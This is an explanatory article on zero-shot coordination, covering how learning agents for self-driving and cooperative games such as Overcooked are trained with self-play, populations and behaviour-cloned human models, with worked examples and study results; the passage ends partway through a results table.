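# Simulating human partners: how learning agents are trained to drive and play with people they have not met

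## Training an agent to work with people it has never met

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent that works well with partners it never met in training, without first practicing with them. An agent is any program that observes a situation and acts in it, such as the software that steers a car or the computer-controlled player in a video game. Its partners are whoever else acts in that situation and affects the result. They may be other programs, but they are often people. A self-driving car, for example, shares the road with thousands of drivers it has never practiced with.

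Agents of this kind learn by trial and error, and they need orders of magnitude more of it than people do, as Lerer and Peysakhovich noted in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018). They therefore usually train in simulation, where other drivers are much harder to simulate than a street. Eugene Vinitsky, a New York University professor who worked on simulated driving at Apple, explained in Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving* that the finished agent will drive among humans, but there are no simulated humans for it to practise with. Training needs some substitute for them.

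### Reward, policy and partner

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, observes the results and occasionally receives a number called the reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single game or drive. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the agent observes. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward over an episode, called the expected return.

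The usual algorithm for making those adjustments is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent first plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the policy's average from that position. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, within a limit. Once the new probability of an action differs from the old one by more than a set ratio, commonly 20 per cent, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective that the algorithm maximises. For example, if the old policy chose a good action half the time, there is no benefit in raising its probability above 60 per cent in that update. The agent then plays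 a fresh batch with the updated policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

PPO began as a method for one agent, but *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reported strong results in four cooperative test environments with very little tuning. A high return means a lone agent is doing well, but with two agents the return depends on both policies, so it becomes, in Vinitsky's phrase, "reward with respect to whom". The policy that scores highest with a given partner, or a given mix of partners, is called the best response to it, and may be useless with a different partner.

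Self-play, the simplest way to provide training partners, uses copies of the learner as all the other players. It needs no human data, and the partners improve as the learner does. How well the trained agent does with people depends on how the players' interests relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. In mixed-motive games, some interests are shared and others are opposed. Traffic is an example, since each driver wants to get somewhere first but none wants a crash.

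### Why a human mistake helps in one game and ruins another

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained the difference with two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In each, the agent moves left or right, a human then moves left or right, and the two moves together determine the agent's score.

In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's score to be low. If the agent goes right, the human's reply leaves it with either 3 or 7. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, because the 3 it is sure to get there is better than the worst it could get by going left. If the human then blunders, the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

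In the cooperative tree, both players want a high score. An agent that assumes a competent partner goes left, because that leads to 8 if the human answers right. If the human blunders, the score is 1, the lowest in the tree. The agent planned just as carefully in the other game, but there it was guaranteed at least 3 whatever the human did, while the 8 here depends on the human's move.

In every two-player zero-sum game, a player can guarantee a minimum result against any opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy, meaning that it guarantees the highest possible minimum. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and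 colleagues, 2022) adds that in a balanced game, such a policy does not lose on average against any opponent. The guarantee therefore holds even against a human who plays nothing like the training opponent.

Recent results support the theory, even in games with hidden information, where self-play can cycle through strategies unless the designers damp it. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which each side conceals the identity of its 40 pieces. The program beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, although he had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained with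 PPO only against its current self. It beat the two strongest human players of that strategy game 189–67 and 32–18. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found over more than 7,000 training runs that specialised game-theoretic algorithms did not outperform generic ones such as PPO.

The guarantee no longer holds once cooperation matters, and Bakhtin and colleagues stress that even infinite computing power would not restore it. In their clearest example, two agents that learn from scratch to talk to each other would almost certainly not arrive at English, so an English speaker could not communicate with them, however well the agents understood each other. The same problem also arises without language. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of conquest in which players need allies, a self-play agent called DORA was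 superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the full game with anyone but copies of itself.

Mixed teams of people and self-trained agents have nevertheless done well in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the teams' success may come mostly from the agents' individual skill rather than from coordination. This is plausible because the teams were also playing against opponents, but the researchers did not test it.

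### Conventions, and a corridor

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both sides follow it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, give the example of two agents that meet face to face and have to get past each other. Suppose the two meet ten times in a corridor and score a point each time both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Suppose also that half of all partners always keep left and the rest always keep right.

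| The agent's policy | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin at every pass | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Keep left once, then copy the partner's last move | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

No policy can average more than 9.5 with an unfamiliar partner, because the first pass is a guess and the copying policy already succeeds on the other nine. Self-play won't necessarily find the copying policy, because two agents that both keep left score 10 out of 10 without looking at each other.

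Researchers expose this weakness with cross-play, in which they train agents in separate runs and then pair them. Half of the self-play runs in the corridor would end up keeping left and half right, so a pair from different runs would fail completely half the time. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the similar example of robots that swerve to avoid each other and crash in half of their cross-play meetings. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that separate training runs in a simulated traffic game with ten agents settled on different sides of the road. Agents that earned high rewards with their training partners earned less with agents from an incompatible run.

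Much of cross-play's appeal is that it takes few resources, but it pairs programs only with other programs. If every training run of a method settles on the same odd habit, the resulting agents will get high cross-play scores even though they would confuse a human partner.

The term zero-shot coordination comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), who defined it more narrowly in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* than most later writers do. In their setting, several designers build agents separately, cannot confer, and want a training rule that all of them could sensibly adopt. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score 1 point if they pull the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, their expected score is 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9, choosing at random among the other nine gives an expected score of 0.11, but both strangers can identify the odd lever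 and score 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play would never choose it, because they can always agree on a lever worth 1. The strangers' choice assumes a partner who reasons the same way. The term is now commonly used without that assumption, for coordination with any unfamiliar partner, including people. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the problem as a key benchmark for coordination between humans and AI.

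A zero-shot agent cannot practise with its partner before the episode, but it can adjust to that partner during the episode. The copying policy in the corridor is fixed once training ends, but it behaves differently with different partners because it responds to what they have done so far. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) recommend that a learned policy also take in the history of the episode, so that it can infer what its partner intends.

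### The training objective

If practice with one partner teaches one convention, the obvious remedy is practice with many. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, set out the standard form. First assemble a partner population of n policies, π₁ to πₙ. Then freeze them, and train a new agent, the cooperator, to find the policy π that maximises

(1/n) × [ J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, πₙ) ]

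where J(π, π₁) is the expected return when the cooperator plays with partner 1, and so on. The solution is a best response to the population as a whole. Freezing matters because the partners cannot learn to accommodate the cooperator, so all of the adapting falls to it.

Ideally, a designer would maximise the expected return over the true distribution of human policies, as Yu and colleagues write it. That distribution is unknown, so the average over the training population is used instead, and the cooperator is only as good as this approximation. The corridor shows how it can fail. When the population contains both kinds of partner, the copying policy scores highest, at 9.5. When it contains only left-keepers, "always left" and "left, then copy" both score 10, so training does not favour either, and the difference appears only when a person keeps right.

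Even when a population covers both sides, it can lack partners who adapt, as this one does. If the copying agent meets someone who also copies but starts on the right, each will switch to the side the other has just left, every time. People do adapt, and in Carroll and colleagues' study, participants worked out an agent's habits and made allowances for them.

### Two meanings of "population-based training"

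The phrase "population-based training" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), who coined it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, meant a way of tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. Many networks train in parallel. From time to time, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one, alters the settings a little and continues training. The method doesn't require partners, and Jaderberg and colleagues also used it for machine translation. Carroll and colleagues applied it to agents that play together. They drew pairs from a population, trained them with PPO, and replaced the worst performers with altered copies of the best.

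*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name "population-based training" for the objective above, in which a cooperator trains against a range of partners, without necessarily copying or replacing any agents. "Training against a population" is a clearer name for that objective, which calls for varied partners, whereas copying the best performers tends to make a population more alike. Strouse and colleagues observe that even without copying, agents that train together for a shared reward drift towards playing the same way. A poor result for population-based training in the strict sense is therefore weak evidence against training with varied partners.

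### What should be in the population?

Most research on zero-shot coordination addresses this question. Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers study the problem in the cooking game Overcooked, and nearly all of them try to cover the range of possible partners. One approach is to make the stand-ins resemble people, such as by fitting a policy to recorded human play (behaviour cloning) or replaying recorded movements unchanged (log replay). The other is to make the stand-ins so varied that a real person's behaviour is familiar to the agent.

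Resemblance needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same actions. For a policy π and a model of human behaviour τ, take each action's probability under π, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under π and τ, and add up the results:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln[ π(a) / τ(a) ]

Suppose that people in the corridor keep left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent. An agent with the same habits has a divergence of 0. One that keeps left 80 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. An even split gives 0.51, and always keeping right gives 2.30. Swapping the two distributions in the formula changes the figure for the even split to 0.37. Bakhtin and colleagues subtract a multiple of the divergence from the agent's reward, using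 a fixed model of human play, the anchor policy, in place of τ. A large multiple keeps the agent close to human habits, while a small one lets it pursue the reward.

A stand-in that matches how often people make each choice can still teach an agent the wrong strategy. "Left 90 per cent of the time" could describe a crowd in which nine people in ten always keep left and the tenth always keeps right, or a crowd of identical people who each choose afresh at every pass. With the consistent people, an agent that starts on the left and then copies its partner's previous choice averages 9.9, while one that always keeps left averages 9. With the changeable people, the copying agent averages about 8.3, while the one that always keeps left still averages 9.

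Training partners should vary, but it is hard to say how. Teiletche and colleagues give the usual argument for variety, that an agent trained with a wider range of partners is more likely to have met one who resembles a new partner. But many measures count two chefs as different when they do the same job by different routes, and an agent learns little from the second. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse population they could for Overcooked. It was more diverse than those of earlier methods, but agents trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. The populations that helped were those from which the agent learned, without explicit instruction, to model what its partner was doing.

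## Why no single model of a human driver or player is accurate enough

The most direct substitute for people in training is a model of them. Driving simulators include several such models, from recordings of real traffic to neural networks trained on weeks of such recordings. Some do not react to the learning agent, and others react in ways that people would not.

### Recorded traffic and car-following rules

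The movements in log replay are entirely human, but they stay the same whatever the learning agent does. If the agent brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind may hit it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the agent's at-fault collisions separately from all other contacts. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017), a rule-based driver instead took over and braked when a recorded car was about to hit the agent from behind.

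Replayed cars also make poor training partners because they don't respond to the agent. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, agents trained among replayed cars caused collisions 0.2–0.3 per cent of the time in that kind of traffic, but 0.8–1.2 per cent when copies of the agent drove all the cars. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) had described a similar problem with models of human drivers in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*. A model that learned to control one car among recorded ones became unreliable when it controlled many, because a small error by one car could disrupt the cars around it.

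Rule-based cars do react. The best-known rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the car ahead. Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, give the equation, here with h for the time gap:

acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

s* = s₀ + vh + vΔv / (2√(ab))

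Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The gap the driver wants, s*, depends on a minimum distance s₀, a preferred time gap h, a normal acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. The exponent δ is usually 4.

Suppose a simulated driver is travelling at 20 metres per second, wants to reach 30, and is 20 metres behind another car. With the settings that Kuefler and colleagues used (s₀ = 1 m, h = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 2.5 m/s²), the driver accelerates at 1.5 m/s² if the car ahead is moving at the same speed. If the car ahead is moving 5 metres per second slower, the driver brakes at about 4 m/s².

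This is sensible behaviour in a queue of traffic, but the equation has no term for a pedestrian, a car merging from the side or a disagreement over who goes first at a junction. It doesn't describe real queues very well either. Kujanpää and colleagues fitted the IDM to recordings of thousands of American drivers on two highways and two city streets. Giving each driver separate parameters worked better than using one set for everyone, but both versions fitted poorly. So did XGBoost, a general-purpose learning algorithm that makes no assumptions about how people follow cars, even on the data it had trained on. The poor fit may be partly due to anomalies in the recordings, which came from video.

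### Cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. It trains a neural network on recorded situations to make the action that a person took in each one more probable. This requires neither a reward nor a simulator.

A clone can do very well in an open-loop test, in which it predicts the next action and the recording supplies the next situation. In closed loop, its own actions determine the next situation. If it steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge of the road. Human drivers are seldom there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. Kuefler and colleagues reported that general driving models made this way were accurate for only a few seconds.

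Even a small error rate matters over a long episode. If a clone has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, only 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent, of 80-step episodes are free of error. The damage depends on whether the clone can recover. If it recovers at once, an average episode contains 0.8 bad steps. If it never recovers from its first error, the average is about 25. Doubling the episode to 160 steps doubles the average to 1.6 for a clone that recovers at once, but more than triples it, to 81, for one that never recovers.

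Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the clone differs from the expert in the situations that the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of clone ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

In the 80-step example, the clone's extra cost is at most 64. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

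Their remedy, DAgger, lets the clone act and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. It adds the answers to the training data and repeats the process. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with little further error, the clone's extra error grows only in proportion to T. However, the expert has to be available throughout training, and researchers cannot ask the strangers in a traffic recording what they would have done.

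*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved in 2020 that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can avoid it when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and one rule covers every time step. The amount of data needed then grows only in proportion to T. For experts who vary their actions, as human drivers do, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in general, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

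### How a cloned driver performed

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, measured the gap between prediction and driving. They trained a clone as the anchor policy for another training method and also tested it on its own. It learned from 30 minutes of driving in 200 short scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Every tenth of a second, the clone chose among 651 combinations of acceleration and steering. In open loop, it matched the recorded choice 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

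The researchers then tested the cloned driver in 10,000 unseen scenes, each 80 steps long. A car succeeded if it came within two metres of where the recorded car finished. When a clone drove one car among replayed ones, it succeeded in 44 per cent of cases, left the road in 19 per cent and collided in 14 per cent. When clones drove every car, 49 per cent succeeded, 15 per cent left the road and 14 per cent collided. The rest neither crashed nor arrived in time. Unfamiliar roads explain little of the failure rate, since only 50 to 52 per cent succeeded even in the 200 training scenes.

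Compounding error, too, explains only part of the clone's failure, much of which came from driving cars it had not learned from. The clone learned only from the car that carried the sensors, because that car's recorded movements were the most precise, but in the main test it could be driving any car in the scene. In a separate comparison, it reached the goal 73 per cent of the time when driving the sensor car and 51 per cent when driving another car chosen at random. The sensor car's recorded actions, rounded to the same 651 options, reached the goal only 78 per cent of the time, so the clone was just five percentage points worse than the recording on the car it had learned from.

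Larger models trained on more data do better. SMART breaks traffic movements into small units and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Cornelisse and colleagues tested versions trained on different amounts of the Waymo data, with some further training in closed loop.

| Human driving data | All collisions among replayed cars | Collisions the model caused among replayed cars | All collisions among copies |
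|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32.0% | 25.0% | 11.9% |
| 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 hours | 11.4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| 30 hours | 6.8% | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Increasing the training data from 10 minutes to 52 days cut collisions with replayed cars by a factor of seven, but only halved collisions among copies of the model. Collisions among copies matter most for a simulator in which the model drives all the traffic. Of the models Cornelisse and colleagues compared, SMART produced the most realistic traffic by a standard score, but not the safest. They suggest that SMART suffers because it was trained on far fewer examples than a self-play agent, and never with a changing set of partners.

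### Why more data is not a complete answer

More recordings would correct some of these errors. Others arise because people differ and change, or because a recording leaves out what they were thinking.

**People differ.** Suppose that half of all drivers always go at a certain junction and half always yield, and that each driver acts over ten time steps. A clone that treats each step separately learns that both actions are equally likely. If it chooses at random at each step, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going every time and the same chance of yielding every time. It therefore acts like a real driver in only about 0.2 per cent of cases, even though it predicts each step as well as it can.

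Giving a clone its previous action as an input lets it repeat that choice, but when Kuefler and colleagues tried this, their models relied too heavily on the previous action, used too little of the other information and drove worse. Another option is to fit a separate model to each driver, as Kujanpää and colleagues did with the IDM. A simulator then needs many models and a realistic mix of them.

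**Goals and attention are hidden.** A recording shows a car's position and speed, but not where the driver meant to go or whether they were looking at the road. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list drivers' traits and intended manoeuvres among the things a model cannot observe. Cornelisse and Vinitsky partly solved the problem by giving the clone its destination, taken from the end of the recording. They could not use the recording in the same way to give the clone information about when a driver was distracted.

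**People adapt to the agent.** Recordings show how people respond to other human drivers. If self-driving cars always give way, people may learn to pull out in front of them, and recordings made before those cars arrived can't show that habit. A model that was accurate when training began can therefore become inaccurate as people adjust to the agent it helped train.

**Driving data contains few crashes.** A training partner most needs to be realistic in the moments before a crash, but crashes are rare. In the Interconnects interview, Vinitsky estimated that human drivers crash once every 20,000 to 100,000 miles and have a fatal collision about once every 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 52 days of driving covers about 37,000 miles, which would contain fewer than two crashes at those rates. The half-hour of driving used to train the cloned driver covers only 15 miles.

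**A learner exploits the model's errors.** Reinforcement learning finds whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if it works only because the simulated people behave differently from real ones. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for cutting in front of another car and loses 100 if it crashes. If 2 per cent of real drivers fail to brake in time, the agent loses 1 point on average each time it cuts in. If only 0.5 per cent of simulated drivers fail to brake, it gains half a point. The model is wrong about 1.5 per cent of drivers, but an agent trained with it learns to cut in at every opportunity.

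### Human-like chess programs

Even in chess, which avoids several of these difficulties, the best models predict little more than half of people's moves. Both players see the whole board, the possible moves are few and clearly defined, and online players have left records of hundreds of millions of games.

The Maia chess programs are the main line of research. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced the first of them in 2020, using networks that predict the move a person will make instead of the best move. Searching ahead, which makes chess programs stronger, made these predictions worse. Each of the nine networks was trained on players of a different rating and predicted moves best near that rating. The network for the weakest players predicted 51 per cent of moves by players rated up to 1600, but 46 per cent of moves by players above 2000.

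*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account. Trained on 169 million games, it predicted 51.7 per cent of moves by players rated up to 1600, 54.2 per cent for those rated between 1600 and 2000, and 53.9 per cent for those rated above 2000. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, matched at most 37, 40 and 45 per cent of moves in the same three groups.

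In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia-3, the newest version, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. It predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 51.6 per cent for the original. Most of the improvement was with strong players. At low and middle ratings, accuracy seems to level off at around 50 per cent. According to Monroe and colleagues, weaker players are inconsistent, so even a better model cannot predict their moves much more often, while strong players are consistent but choose moves that are harder to work out. Giving a small version of the model the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent. Most of that gain was with weaker players, probably because the earlier positions contain information about the player.

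A program can imitate a player well even if the player's moves are hard to predict. Suppose a player in a certain position chooses move A half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. A program that chooses in the same proportions is a perfect stand-in, although nobody could predict the player's move more than half the time. A program that always plays A matches the player's move as often as any prediction could, but it is a poor stand-in because it never plays B or C. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy as a measure because it fails to capture the natural variability of human choices.

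A model of everyone at a given rating also doesn't capture how any one player plays. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on one person's games can add 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy, but it needs at least 5,000 games and is ineffective with about 1,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) found that such training added only half a point when data were scarce, and that starting from models of other individual players worked better.

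Good models of individuals may still not show what happens when those individuals meet. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players from their games against players outside the group, then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. One method mainly made the proportions of wins, draws and losses more realistic. Another made the openings much more realistic but had little effect on results. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the second method's models to the eight players, the correct one gave the closest match in openings, so the models had learned something about the individuals. A combination that Hanna tried after seeing these findings improved both measures. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the models could not resign or agree to a draw.

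Players also adjust to their opponents. When Tang and colleagues changed only the opponent's rating, up to 6 per cent of Maia-2's predicted moves changed, compared with up to 22 per cent when they changed only the player's own rating. The effect is modest, but the best move in chess does not depend on the opponent's rating, whereas the right action on the road often depends on what the other driver is about to do.

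### Would a perfect model be enough?

Some developers hope to train self-driving cars inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will unfold, including what other drivers will do. In the 2025 Interconnects interview, Vinitsky said that world models do not contain robust human drivers. If they did, Vinitsky argued, developers would have little need for reinforcement learning, because they could put one of those drivers in charge of the self-driving car.

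The argument works if the aim is to drive as well as people do, but a perfect copy of human drivers would crash as often as they do, so it would fall short if the aim is to drive better. Vinitsky said that a policy trained without any recordings of human driving crashed once in a million miles, at most a tenth of the estimated rate for people. The policy's crash rate comes from simulation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

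Chess provides firmer evidence. Monroe and colleagues trained a network on human games to produce Maia-3. They trained another network of the same design on games that the program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, and it made Leela strong enough to win several tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Both networks learned by imitation, but the second imitated superhuman games, which Leela could play only because it had already learned through reinforcement learning.

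Imitating people perfectly may not be the best way to get along with them. In the corridor, an agent that perfectly imitated a left-keeper or a right-keeper would average 5 successful passes out of 10, while one that followed its partner's last move would average 9.5. Accurate human models would still be valuable for training, because an agent could learn the better policy by practising with models of both kinds of people.

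## A cloned human partner in the game Overcooked (2019)

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a crude model of a person could be a useful training partner. They used about 16 games per kitchen to clone human players of a cooking game, trained an agent with the clone, then had the agent play with real people. Newer methods have outperformed their agent, but much of the later research uses their game and addresses questions they raised. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still testing new agents in the same five kitchens, partly with cloned human players.

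### The game and its kitchens

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two chefs on a small grid have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example by picking up an onion. Onions and dishes never run out, and a test game lasts 400 steps.

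| Kitchen | Layout | What the chefs have to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Keeping out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Separate rooms, one close to the onions and the other close to the serving counter | Each doing the jobs that are quick from their side |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise |
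| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes in one room, pots and serving counter in the other | Passing things across, since neither chef can make a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | Handing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

### One clone for training, another for testing

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They discarded incomplete games and those with scores below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They divided the games at random into two groups and fitted a behaviour clone to each group. One clone became the training partner. The other, called the human proxy, took no part in training and stood in for people in tests. Without the split, an agent could have scored well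 just by learning the quirks of the clone it was tested with.

Because there was so little data, the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the distance to the nearest onion, instead of the full grid. Clones also tended to get stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. With these changes, most clones in the first three kitchens in the table scored about as well with a copy of themselves as an average person did. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did considerably worse.

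The agent, called PPO_BC, learned through PPO while the training clone controlled the other chef. Training with the clone from the start went badly in most kitchens, because the agent let a competent clone do all the cooking and never learned to play well itself. The researchers therefore first paired the agent with a copy of itself (self-play), then gradually replaced the copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, they did this between 500,000 and 3 million training steps. The gradual switch wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, because an idle agent there earns no reward.

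### Results with the human proxy

The researchers compared PPO_BC with an agent trained in self-play, an agent from population-based training (PBT) in the strict sense, and the training clone itself. As a benchmark, they also trained an agent directly with the human proxy.

The self-play and PBT agents scored very highly with the partners they had trained with. With the human proxy, they struggled to match the scores of the training clone, which had only learned to copy people. PPO_BC did better and came closer to the benchmark. The proxy is slow and makes mistakes, which limits any partner's score, but this doesn't explain the failure of self-play, because the benchmark agent did far better with the same proxy.

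Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, a program that computes near-optimal moves for both chefs, makes its own first move, and recomputes after seeing what its partner did. The calculations were feasible in only two kitchens. The planner did very well with a copy of itself but far worse with the proxy, apparently because it assumed its partner would never waste time. Its score recovered when the researchers gave it the proxy's exact policy. When they gave it the training clone's policy instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. A rough human model was good enough for the learning agent but not for the planner, which treated the clone's most likely move as certain.

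### Sixty people

In the test with people, 60 Mechanical Turk participants each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with PPO_BC scored highest overall, and the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The F statistic compares the variation between the three types with the variation within each, and would be close to 1 if the type made no difference. In separate comparisons, teams with PPO_BC scored higher than teams with either self-play (p = .01) or PBT (p < .01) agents.

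PPO_BC's advantage came from the Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring layouts, where a person paired with it sometimes outscored two people playing together. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of human play, PPO_BC only scored about as well as the better of the two alternatives.

The statistical results depend somewhat on which games are included. Before the main analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, many of them because participants ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, PPO_BC still beat PBT, but its lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06).

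Strouse and colleagues tested their own version of the clone-trained agent in a larger study with 114 people. It again beat self-play (p < .001), though an agent trained without any human data beat both. Human data may still be worth collecting. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that agents trained on human data played better with real people than agents trained on simulated populations, particularly in a new and more complex kitchen.

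### What the agents did differently

Carroll and colleagues watched the games to explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would stand waiting for a soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and PBT agents usually expected players to move in one direction for a given task. If a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

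PPO_BC was more flexible and used both pots, depending on the situation. In the ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to collect soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the direction the person had chosen. But training with a clone does not reliably produce this flexibility. When Strouse and colleagues measured pot use, their clone-trained agent strongly preferred one pot.

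PPO_BC's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play and PBT agents always carried soup to the serving counter by the same route, even if someone was standing in the way. People learned to keep clear, which the proxy could not do. This mostly helped the self-play and PBT agents, since people had less need to accommodate PPO_BC. PPO_BC also could not learn to use people's adaptability, because the clone it trained with never adapted. The results with people and with the proxy are also not strictly comparable, because after the study the researchers improved their training settings and updated the simulated results but did not repeat the test with people.

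### Was the clone useful because it was human or because it was noisy?

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with a clone encounters a wider range of situations. That alone might make the agent a better partner, whether or not the clone resembles a person.

They thought this unlikely, because PBT should also make agents more robust, yet the PBT agents had the same problems. But their PBT population contained only three agents, which Strouse and colleagues suggest may have ended up playing alike. When Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents together, without copying or replacing any, those agents delivered about as many soups with people as the clone-trained agent did.

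Carroll and colleagues' other argument was that the planner also did badly with the proxy, even though it can compute a move in any situation, including unfamiliar ones. This is better evidence that an agent needs to know how its partner behaves. It doesn't show that a rough model of the partner is enough, since the planner had one and still failed.

More recent work has found that unfamiliar situations matter a great deal. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and paired them with one another. They then trained ten more, but at intervals they let these agents play with one another, saved every tenth situation that arose, and started later practice games from those situations. Each agent still practised only with its own copies, so no two could develop a shared convention.

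| Kitchen | Ordinary agent with its own copy | Ordinary agents with each other | Agents trained from varied starts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
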